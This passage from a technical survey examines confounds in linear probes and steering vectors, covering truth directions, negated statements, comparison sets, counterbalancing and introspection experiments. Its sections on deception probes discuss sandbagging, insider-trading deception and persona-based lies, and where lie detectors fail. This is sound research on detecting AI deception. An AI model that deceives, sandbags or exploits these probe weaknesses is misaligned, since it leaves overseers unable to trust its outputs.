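In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used such pairs to look for a truth direction without using labels for which answers were true. They hoped this would reveal what a model knows even when people can't check the answer or the model's output is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, first subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This removes the average effect of the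 answer word. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, true answers are equally common in both groups, and the difference between true and false answers remains after the subtraction.

The method then trains a probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. If $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities for the two answers to question $i$, the probe minimises the average of

$$L_i = \big(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2$$

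The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

The probe's average accuracy over five models and ten datasets was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for any general preference for one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

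Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could give $p_i^+ = 1$ and $p_i^- = 0$ for every question containing the letter "q", and the reverse for every other question, which would make both terms of the loss exactly zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training will find it.

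One experiment planted a feature in the data to see what unsupervised training would find. Each film review appeared in a pair of prompts, one giving its sentiment as "positive" and the other as "negative". Either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each pair, was added to the end of both prompts. In the model Chinchilla-70B, Contrast-Consistent Search and two simpler unsupervised methods then predicted the review's sentiment no better than guessing. The simpler methods predicted the planted word with high accuracy. Of the 50 Contrast-Consistent Search probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number predicted the planted word perfectly.

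A word shared by both members of a pair can affect the result if it interacts with the wording that differs between them, even though its own effect cancels when the members are compared. For example, if changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activations differently before "Banana" than before "Shed", the differences within pairs still depend on the planted word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the answer repeats the word she used, rather than track her beliefs. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

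In the subtlest version, the prompt included no opinion from Alice about the text in question, only an explanation that she always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer even for companies.

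Burns has suggested that a researcher could list the few features that behave like truth and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. They have not counted such features, but their experiments show that one sentence in a prompt can create a feature prominent enough to replace the intended one.

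Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The planted words were random, so they were about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Labels therefore solve the problem of a prominent feature only when that feature is uncorrelated with the answer.

### Negated statements

*The Geometry of Truth* used labelled statements with fixed wording, such as "The city of Paris is in France". In these statements, truth goes together perfectly with another attribute, namely whether the city and the country belong together. Adding "not" breaks the link:

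| Statement | True | City and country match |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

Let $a$ be the effect of truth on the activations and $b$ the effect of a match. The imbalance of matching is 1 among the affirmative statements and −1 among the negated ones, so the two differences of means are

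$$v_{\text{aff}} = a + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{neg}} = a - b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the cosine between these vectors is

$$\cos(v_{\text{aff}}, v_{\text{neg}}) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2}$$

This is −0.8 if matching has three times the effect of truth, zero if the effects are equal, and 0.8 if truth has three times the effect of matching. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false affirmative statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and aligned in layers after that. The directions for statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model.

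A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore fail completely on negated ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when the probe gets every comparison backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated versions of the same facts was close to 0. In the middle layers, such probes worked well on both. A researcher who chose layer 4 for its high accuracy would have a probe for something like matching rather than truth.

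Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler described the same structure differently in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In models of various sizes from several families, they found one direction that points from false to true for all statements, and a second that points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. For the statements about cities, the second direction is the one that points from mismatched to matched. It can be treated as a confound or as an interaction between truth and negation, and these statements aren't enough to tell which it is. Either way, pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the second direction and leaves the general one.

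Negated statements also help separate truth from the likelihood of the text, another possible confound. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of statements about cities correlated at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned them. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about Spanish vocabulary and their negations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

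To test whether wording alone predicts a statement's truth, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on short word sequences from the statements, without any activations. Their accuracy was close to chance on most of the truth datasets. Classifiers trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because they had learned which numbers tend to come first in a true statement. So wording explains little of the success of truth probes within a dataset. But this test can't rule out a confound such as matching, because detecting it requires some knowledge of geography, which these classifiers lack.

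### Transfer between kinds of truth

If a vector represents truth, it should work on statements unlike those used to derive it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred among three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between other kinds of task. The paper concludes that different tasks use perpendicular directions for truth, and that there is no universal truth direction.

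That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because each dataset also has its own confounds. Suppose truth adds the same vector of length 1 in every task, and each task's own confound adds a vector of length 3 in an unrelated direction. The vectors from any two tasks then have a cosine of only 0.1, even though both contain the same truth vector. Pooling nine such tasks would raise the cosine with truth from 0.32 to 0.71, because the unrelated confounds partly cancel.

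*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports much better transfer in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four and on some honesty tests that used the model's own responses. They failed on sycophantic lies and "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each one. The paper cites this as evidence that general truth directions exist.

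The pooled result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the example with nine tasks, the pooled vector contains one ninth of each task's own confound. These confounds would be enough to separate true from false in each task even if the tasks shared no truth direction. To show that the pooled probe captures a general direction, researchers would have to leave out one kind of lie during training and then test on it. The transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence, because each of those probes was trained on only one type.

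Even perfect transfer can be uninformative when the test shares a confound with the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small model's honest answers and lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each subject. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. But all the prompts for lies began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The imbalance of the fiction game is 1 in every subject, so a probe that detects the game would transfer perfectly. The paper points this out and suggests training on one format for lying and testing on another.

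### A deception probe on new situations

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered honestly or deceptively. They then tested the probe on quite different situations, which were two stages of an insider trading scenario and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 for the two stages and 0.61 for sandbagging.

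The activations contained enough information for a better probe. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on the new situations using only these directions had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the role-play probe failed because it weighted the wrong directions.

They then searched for the directions that transfer. Starting with none, they added principal components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on the new situation and refitting the weights on the role-play data. With about 14 components, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.83 for sandbagging, and with about 15 it rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for the harder stage of insider trading. They conclude that a small set of directions encodes a form of deception common to these situations.

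This search's success is hard to interpret because it used labels from the new situations. Even if deception in role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of the 100 components would have weights of the same sign in both by chance, and the search could pick those out. Testing on held-out examples of sandbagging doesn't prevent this, because the same chance matches hold there too.

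The last experiment avoids this problem by selecting components without using data from the new situations. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference should generalise. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 for the harder stage of insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 for sandbagging. This is better evidence that attributes specific to the role-play examples contributed to the probe's poor generalisation, although the experiment covers only one model and one training dataset.

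### Truth against persona, likelihood and compliance

The most detailed tests of particular confounds come from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave three language models 15 personas who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and about 100 questions for each persona. Every model answered each question once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 responses. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

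In this design, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the persona. In a second test, both answers therefore follow the persona prompt, which reduces the persona imbalance from 1 to 0. But this also puts the true answer at a disadvantage, because it is now unlikely text and goes against the instruction to play the character.

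To separate these possible explanations, they built three more tests in which truth conflicts with one other attribute:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model considers another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
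- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

They applied eight probes from earlier work, one in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
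|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| True and false facts, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
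| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two older probes trained on both affirmative and negated facts were nearly perfect when truth conflicted with likelihood, which is what balancing the two kinds of statement should achieve. Two of the older probes lost almost no performance when both answers followed the persona prompt. One of these was trained on pairs of true and false answers to identical prompts, so it could not have learned to use the prompt to tell them apart.

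All of them fail on compliance. The only older probe with a high score was built from "Are you being deceptive?", and its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their own tests. Reversing it again gives scores of 0.80, 0.34, 0.36, 1.00 and 0.04, so it fails on compliance like the others. Only this probe and the "helpful AI" probe were made by subtracting one activation from another. Each uses a single pair of answers, so its weaknesses may not apply to averages over many pairs.

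The new probe is trained on the facts in chat format, with one more topic and additional examples in which the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer disobeys the instruction. The training data therefore includes all four combinations of truth and compliance, just as negation provides all four combinations of truth and matching. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes perfect scores on the three specialised tests unsurprising. The persona test is more informative because the training data included no personas. On that test, the new probe's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the closest older probe.

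They suggest that likelihood, persona belief and compliance at least partly explain why older probes fail on the personas. The table supports this only weakly. The probe with the worst compliance score, 0.03, had an AUROC of 0.90 under the shared persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for likelihood and persona belief, but its AUROC was only 0.33. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still had an AUROC of 0.17 under the persona prompt. They note that there are probably further, unidentified confounds.

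### Format, instructions or different kinds of deception

These results suggest that topic is the least important reason for failure. Probes trained on cities and Spanish vocabulary can classify the claims of astrologers and medieval physicians, and probes also transfer between general-knowledge datasets.

The format of the examples matters more. The first probe in the table was trained on facts written as plain statements, and the second on the same facts written as the assistant's reply in a chat. The AUROC under the shared persona prompt rose from 0.61 to 0.89, although the second probe also read the activation at a different token.

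Instructions can have an even larger effect. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when only the prompt before the true answers changed. But the two probes trained on instructions about honesty used almost the same texts and scored 0.82 and 0.44 on the shared persona prompt, so the prompt isn't the whole explanation. One came from the main direction of variation in the differences within pairs and the other from logistic regression, and they also differed in how their layers were chosen.

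Part of the disagreement about personas is over what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Others might say that a flat-earther persona is sincere when it calls the Earth flat. On that view, a probe that classified the statement as honest would be detecting a different concept, rather than failing to detect the intended one.

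Some evidence also suggests that models represent different kinds of deception differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models trained from them. In the base models, probes transferred considerably better between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies, and the probes' directions were more similar. Differences in topic or wording between the datasets can't easily explain this, because they would affect both kinds of model. Training a model to be an assistant seems to make its representation of sycophantic lies less like its representation of other falsehoods.

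Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also argue that deception is not a single thing. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because choosing the best of several probes after seeing the results would raise the score even if the types were identical. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that this limit is achievable when the type is known in advance. The choice of instructions used to make the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Researchers often choose these instructions with little testing, and their effect could come from confounds as easily as from different kinds of deceptive intent.

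A probe can also fail on a different model because the activations have shifted. Leask and Al Moubayed found that some probes made for a base model did poorly on its fine-tuned version partly because fine-tuning had applied a simple transformation to the activation space. In such cases, the new model may still represent the concept, but the old vector no longer points in its direction.

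## Choosing and balancing the comparison set

Many of the confounds described so far arose because the comparison examples lacked something the target examples had. For example, a probe for lies can learn to detect a fiction game only if the honest examples don't contain one. The comparison set also helps define the concept. Subtracting the average activation for hate gives a different vector for love than subtracting the average for indifference, and neither is wrong.

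### Four things to subtract

Suppose a researcher has several hundred love letters, and that their average activation is the sum of four parts:

$$\mu_{\text{love}} = m + g + e + \ell$$

Here $m$ is common to all text, $g$ to letters, $e$ to emotional writing, and $\ell$ is specific to love. Write $h$ for the part specific to hate, and $\bar{o}$ for the average of the parts specific to a range of other emotions. Each comparison set then leaves something different:

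| Comparison set | Its average | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hate letters (an opposite) | $m + g + e + h$ | $\ell - h$ |
| Business letters (a neutral set) | $m + g$ | $\ell + e$ |
| General training text (the whole dataset) | $m$ | $\ell + e + g$ |
| Letters about many other emotions (other classes) | $m + g + e + \bar{o}$ | $\ell - \bar{o}$ |

A probe built with business letters as the comparison set will also respond to angry letters, because they contain $e$. If the comparison set is general text, the probe will respond to letters of any kind. In steering, the same extra parts could make a news report more emotional or turn it into a letter.

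Subtracting an opposite concept removes the most shared material, but it also adds the negative of that concept. ojorgensen made this point about the popular vector "love minus hate", which represents less hate as well as more love. If the network represents love ($\ell$) and hate ($h$) as two ends of one axis, then $h = -\ell$ and the difference is $2\ell$. But if they are directions of equal length at right angles, the difference has a cosine of 0.71 with love, and a text that expresses love and hate equally scores zero on it, the same as a text that expresses neither.

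It is hard to tell from a single output what subtracting a concept did. ojorgensen gave GPT-2 Small the story opening about a boy kicking a football and steered it with the average activation for fantasy stories minus the average for sports stories. The story moved to a lake and a magical creature. Subtracting sports could have caused the shift away from football, but the fantasy vector made without any sports stories also moved Llama-2 away from football.

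Subtracting many other classes spreads the unwanted part thinly. With ten other emotions, the vector contains only a tenth of the negative of hate. But this choice makes the vectors for different classes depend on one another. If a researcher subtracts the overall mean from each of $K$ equally common classes, the resulting vectors add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them is

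$$\bar{c} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Subtracting the mean across all classes from each class's mean activation makes the vectors exact opposites when there are two classes, whatever the classes are. With three classes, the average cosine between vectors is −0.5, and with 11 it is −0.1. A negative cosine between joy and boredom is therefore evidence that the network represents them as opposites only if it is clearly below the average for that number of classes. Adding a class also changes the vectors for all the others. These effects matter for the emotion vectors in Claude, which researchers made by subtracting a mean across emotions.

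*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) argues against choosing the most extreme opposite for the longer vector it gives. For a "vegan" persona, the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the number of examples grew, but steering improved. The formula for sampling error predicts this shrinkage, because much of the length of a vector made from few examples is noise. The experiment shows that length is a poor guide to quality, but it doesn't show that extreme opposites are a poor choice, because it varied the number of examples rather than how extreme they were.

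### Mean-centring

In mean-centring, named by Jorgensen and colleagues, the researcher subtracts the model's average activation over a sample of its training text. The main advantage is that the researcher doesn't need an opposite for the concept, since some concepts, such as fantasy, have no obvious one.

They compared it with other choices by having GPT-2 Small complete toxic internet comments. Separate models then scored the completions for toxicity and positive sentiment. The average over a set of loving texts minus the training average did best on both measures. It did better than the same loving average with nothing subtracted, which is a clean comparison because only the subtraction differed. It also did better than "Love" minus "Hate", but that vector came from two single words, while the loving average came from a dataset written by GPT-3.5. This second result doesn't show that general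 text is a better comparison set than an opposite.

When Jorgensen and colleagues used averaged vectors to make GPT-J-6B perform six tasks, most of the gain in accuracy from centring came from two of them, naming capitals and translating English into French. They also found no sign that centring helped most at the layers where the offset shared by all text is most pronounced, as it should if removing that offset were the whole explanation for the gain.

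In later work, Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the average over their full dataset of reasoning chains and tested the resulting vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding or subtracting a vector changed how often the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples, which supports the method in practice. However, a model can't backtrack in its first sentence, so backtracking passages come later in a chain than the average token, and the backtracking vector may include information about position.

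The experiment with skewed AxBench datasets is a clearer warning, because subtracting an overall average gave vectors that mostly represented the topic. Subtracting the average removes only what all the texts share, so it doesn't remove a topic that is much more common among the target examples than elsewhere.

### Baseline words in introspection experiments

Recent experiments on introspection in language models depend heavily on the comparison set. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one.

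To make the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with each of 100 baseline words in place of "bread". This removes the effect of the prompt, but makes the vector depend on the baseline words. Most are concrete nouns, such as desks, gondolas, bacon and glaciers, and only about a dozen are clearly abstract, such as justice, patience and courage.

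Let $k$ be the component that concrete nouns share in the model's activations. The baseline average contains about $0.87k$, so subtracting it leaves only $0.13k$ in the vector for a concrete word and puts $-0.87k$ in the vector for an abstract word. All the abstract words' vectors would share a sizeable component meaning "not a physical object", which would also make those vectors longer.

Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was best at detecting and naming abstract nouns. This may reflect the model itself, but the baseline could have contributed. It contains no abstract nouns, which could make their vectors longer and the injections stronger, and models often miss weak injections. However, the baseline also contains no famous people, countries or verbs, and the model did less well on all three, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. Repeating the experiment with a baseline of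 abstract nouns would help show whether the choice of baseline affected the result.

The choice of baseline also affects what the negative of a vector means. The negative of "love minus hate" is "hate minus love", but the negative of Lindsey's vector for bread is an average of 100 words minus bread, which has no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected these negative vectors about as well as the ordinary ones, but the words it produced for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. The model can therefore detect an injected vector even when the vector doesn't correspond to a concept it could name.

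Whether the introspection results would hold with different baseline words is still an open question. Drawing another 100 words of the same kind should change the vectors little. If activations for different words scatter independently around a common mean, two vectors for the same word, made with separate baselines of $N$ words, have a cosine of about $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.99 for 100 words and 0.83 for five. Using a different kind of word could change them more. If the new baseline moves the average by as much as the length of the original vector, at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new vectors falls to 0.71.

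*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains a partial test, although its purpose was different. The researchers injected one concept minus another into Gemma3-27B, and then the reverse. The baseline average cancels in such a difference:

$$(x_A - \bar{x}) - (x_B - \bar{x}) = x_A - x_B$$

One experiment used 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often when each was injected alone. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs made from concepts it usually missed. Detection therefore doesn't require a baseline of many words. But the experiment measured whether the model noticed an injection, not whether it could name the concept.

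Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the *rate* of detection may well depend on the baseline. The researchers calculated the average difference between the vectors of often-detected and rarely detected concepts. They then replaced each often-detected concept's component along this direction with that of a rarely detected concept, and detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. The reverse swap raised detection of the rarely detected concepts from 8.8% to 34.2%. Moving the baseline along this direction would shift this component of every concept vector, so it would probably make all the concepts easier or harder to detect.

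In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models. They used 821 concepts and subtracted activations for neutral prompts. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of the 4,733 wrong guesses in Qwen3-235B and was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

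When a model gives the same wrong answer, "apple", each time, it is more likely to be saying the word by default, though a component that the comparison set left in all the vectors could also have this effect. Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Lindsey found that "apple" and "elephant" were a Claude model's most common false reports when he had injected nothing. The default explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama rarely answered "apple" when asked to name a word.

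A direct test would keep the model, words, layer and vector length fixed while changing the baseline used to build the vectors, using abstract nouns, verbs and names, for example. It would then compare how often the model detected and named each concept. Lindsey says that his vectors may carry unintended meanings, and recommends trying different ways of making them.

### Matched pairs and counterbalancing

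Matched pairs give each target example its own comparison, but they aren't always available. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, steered models towards truthfulness by contrasting correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. For sentiment they used film reviews, which don't come in pairs, so they subtracted the average activation over negative reviews from the average over positive ones. If the positive reviews discuss different kinds of film from the negative ones, that difference remains in the vector.

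*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* matches prompts particularly closely by adding to the same multiple-choice question either the answer that shows a behaviour or the answer that doesn't. As in the contrast pairs for truth, subtraction cancels the question but leaves the difference between the answer tokens. If "Yes" always shows the behaviour, the vector includes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

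The remedy is counterbalancing, which means writing the questions so that "Yes" shows the behaviour in half of them and "No" in the other half. Let $a$ be the effect of the behaviour and $y$ the effect of saying "Yes" instead of "No". The difference within pair $i$ is

$$d_i = a + s_i\, y$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 if "No" does. The average is $a + \bar{s}\,y$, so $y$ disappears if the two kinds of question are equally common. Exact balance is better than assigning the answers at random. With 700 pairs, random assignment typically leaves an $\bar{s}$ of about 0.04 in one direction or the other. If $y$ is ten times as long as $a$, the leftover part is still almost 40% as long as $a$.

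*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of axis in real activations. It used about 700 pairs per task to steer models towards personality traits and other personas. The differences within pairs fell into two clusters, separated by an axis that came from the answer format rather than the target behaviour.

Counterbalancing removes $y$ from the average but leaves it in each pair's difference. If $y$ is three times as long as $a$ and at right angles to it, each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with $a$, even though the average is exactly $a$. Low agreement between pairs, usually a warning sign, would here be a side effect of a good design, so researchers should measure agreement separately for the "Yes" and "No" questions.

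Some attributes are harder to counterbalance because they depend on the model. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) averaged 80 differences between correct and wrong answers. The projected vectors reversed direction depending on whether the model favoured the correct or the wrong answers, although the labels stayed the same. A researcher who uses only questions that the model answers correctly therefore can't separate correctness from the model's preference.

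Including equal numbers of questions that the model gets right and wrong may not remove its preferences from the average. The paper also reports that stronger preferences produce larger differences, which carry more weight in an average. Suppose preference contributes 3 units in each pair where the model favours the correct answer, and −1 unit in each pair where it favours the wrong one. With 50 pairs of each kind, the average still contains 1 unit of preference. The researcher would have to balance the strength of the preferences as well as the number of pairs.

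### Full crossing

In a fully crossed design, every version of the concept occurs with every version of the confound. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) does this for refusal by pairing each of 100 harmless instructions with each of 100 refusals and each of 100 compliant replies, which gives 10,000 refusal examples and 10,000 compliant ones. Every instruction appears 100 times in each group, so the topics are exactly balanced.

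As with repeated sentence templates, the vector is less precise than 10,000 examples would suggest, because the wording of the refusals averages out over only 100 cases. The design also doesn't separate refusal from anything else that most refusals share and compliant replies lack, such as apologies. To remove the effect of apologies, the researcher would have to include blunt refusals and apologetic acceptances. Because all the instructions are harmless, the vector may also miss whatever is specific to refusing a harmful request.

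Whether an attribute is crossed or left out matters in the age and gender example from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. The paper's method adds a vector to the output of the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. A vector built from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man" changed gender along with age.

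Let $a$ be the effect of "old" instead of "young", $b$ the effect of "man" instead of "woman", and $c$ an extra effect that appears only for old men. Three sets of pairs then give these vectors:

| Pairs | Vector |
|---|---|
| young woman → old man | $a + b + c$ |
| young woman → old woman, and young man → old man | $a + \tfrac{1}{2}c$ |
| young person → old person | about $a + \delta b$ |

In the last row, $\delta$ is how much more strongly the encoder associates "old person" than "young person" with men. Writing "person" removes gender from the prompt, but some of the confound remains if the encoder still tends to represent "old person" as a man. The crossed pairs in the middle row avoid this because they state the gender each time.

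The paper uses "young person" and "old person", and its sample images show age changing with much less change in gender. But it also switched from averaging over the whole prompt to averaging only the encoder's output for the words "young" and "old". This alone could have removed much of the effect of gender. In an encoder that processes text from left to right, for instance, the output for "old" can't depend on the word "man" that follows it. The images show that the two changes work together, but not how much each contributed.

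### Pairs written by a language model

A language model wrote the pairs for the age vector, which is now a common way to get matched examples. The paper argues that this method keeps the rest of each prompt constant, but the model also needed explicit instructions to produce balanced pairs. A researcher can check pairs of five- or six-word prompts by reading them, but longer texts are harder to check.

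Suppose a researcher asks a model for 200 happy letters and 200 sad ones. The happy letters might be shorter and full of exclamation marks, while most of the sad ones mention rain or empty chairs. All these differences would enter the vector, however many letters the model wrote.

Writing habits that appear equally in both sets of texts, such as a polished tone or a moral at the end, cancel in the subtraction, but they can still limit what the vector represents. If the model under study represents happiness differently in polished prose than in text messages, a vector computed from polished texts will represent happiness in polished prose.

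Subtracting the comparison group's average cancels the writer's style only if the same model wrote both groups. ojorgensen used 200 ChatGPT stories per genre, each about eight lines long, and subtracted the average over ordinary training text. This left both the story form and ChatGPT's style in the vectors, which may be why the sports vector gave words such as "clenched" and "grit". Similarly, GPT-3.5 wrote the loving texts that Jorgensen and colleagues used, so some of the texts' effect on toxic comments could have come from GPT-3.5's politeness.

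Researchers can look for such differences before they compute any activations. They can compare the lengths and punctuation of the two groups and list the words most characteristic of each. They can also delete the words that name the concept and train a simple text classifier on the remaining text. If the classifier still separates the groups easily, the examples differ in more than those words, although some of the difference may be legitimate, since a sad letter has to contain something sad. Researchers can also have a second model write half of each group and check whether the vectors from the two writers agree.

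### When PCA removes the concept

Some methods replace the average of the differences within pairs with their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally begins by subtracting the mean of the data, which for differences within pairs is the difference of means.

The error is complete when the target prompt stays the same. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post about a library for making steering vectors, describes pairs in which the positive prompt is always "Tell me about oceans" and the negative prompt goes through a list of baseline words. Let $p$ be the activation for the positive prompt, $n_i$ the activation for baseline word $i$, and $\bar{n}$ the baseline average. The differences and their mean are

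$$d_i = p - n_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{d} = p - \bar{n}$$

The mean $\bar{d}$ is exactly the vector that Lindsey's method would produce. Subtracting it gives

$$d_i - \bar{d} = -(n_i - \bar{n})$$

and $p$ has disappeared. PCA then finds the direction along which the baseline words differ most from one another. It would return the same direction for oceans, justice or bread.

For example, suppose the positive prompt is at (5, 0) and four baseline words are at (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average difference is (5, 0), which lies along the concept direction. After centring, the differences vary only in the second coordinate, so PCA returns (0, 1), at right angles to the concept direction.

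The post reports that, at every layer, the library's vector had a cosine of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first principal component of the baseline words alone, as the algebra implies. The library's vectors from separate halves of the data had cosines of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means. This instability could have alerted a researcher, but if the baseline words had differed mainly along one strong axis, such as concrete versus abstract, the vector would have been stable and still had nothing to do with oceans.

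The post limits its claim to pairs with a fixed positive prompt. In ordinary pairs, centring (subtracting the mean difference) also removes the concept's average effect, so PCA can recover the direction only if the concept's strength varies enough from pair to pair. Reversing the sign of a random half of the differences before centring avoids this loss, because the mean is then close to zero and the concept becomes a source of variation that PCA can find.

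Reversing signs doesn't help PCA find the concept if another attribute varies more. In the counterbalanced pairs, $d_i = a + s_i y$, where the answer component $y$ is three times as long as the behaviour component $a$ and so contributes nine times as much squared length. PCA therefore returns $y$ with or without the reversed signs, while the plain average returns $a$.

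## Removing unwanted directions from a finished vector

Balancing requires some control over the examples. A researcher may have only a finished vector, or examples in which every target has the confound and no comparison does. In either case, the researcher can estimate the direction of the confound from other texts and remove it from the vector.

### Deleting one direction

Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the confound. The dot product $u \cdot v$ is the amount of $v$ that lies along $u$, and subtracting that amount gives

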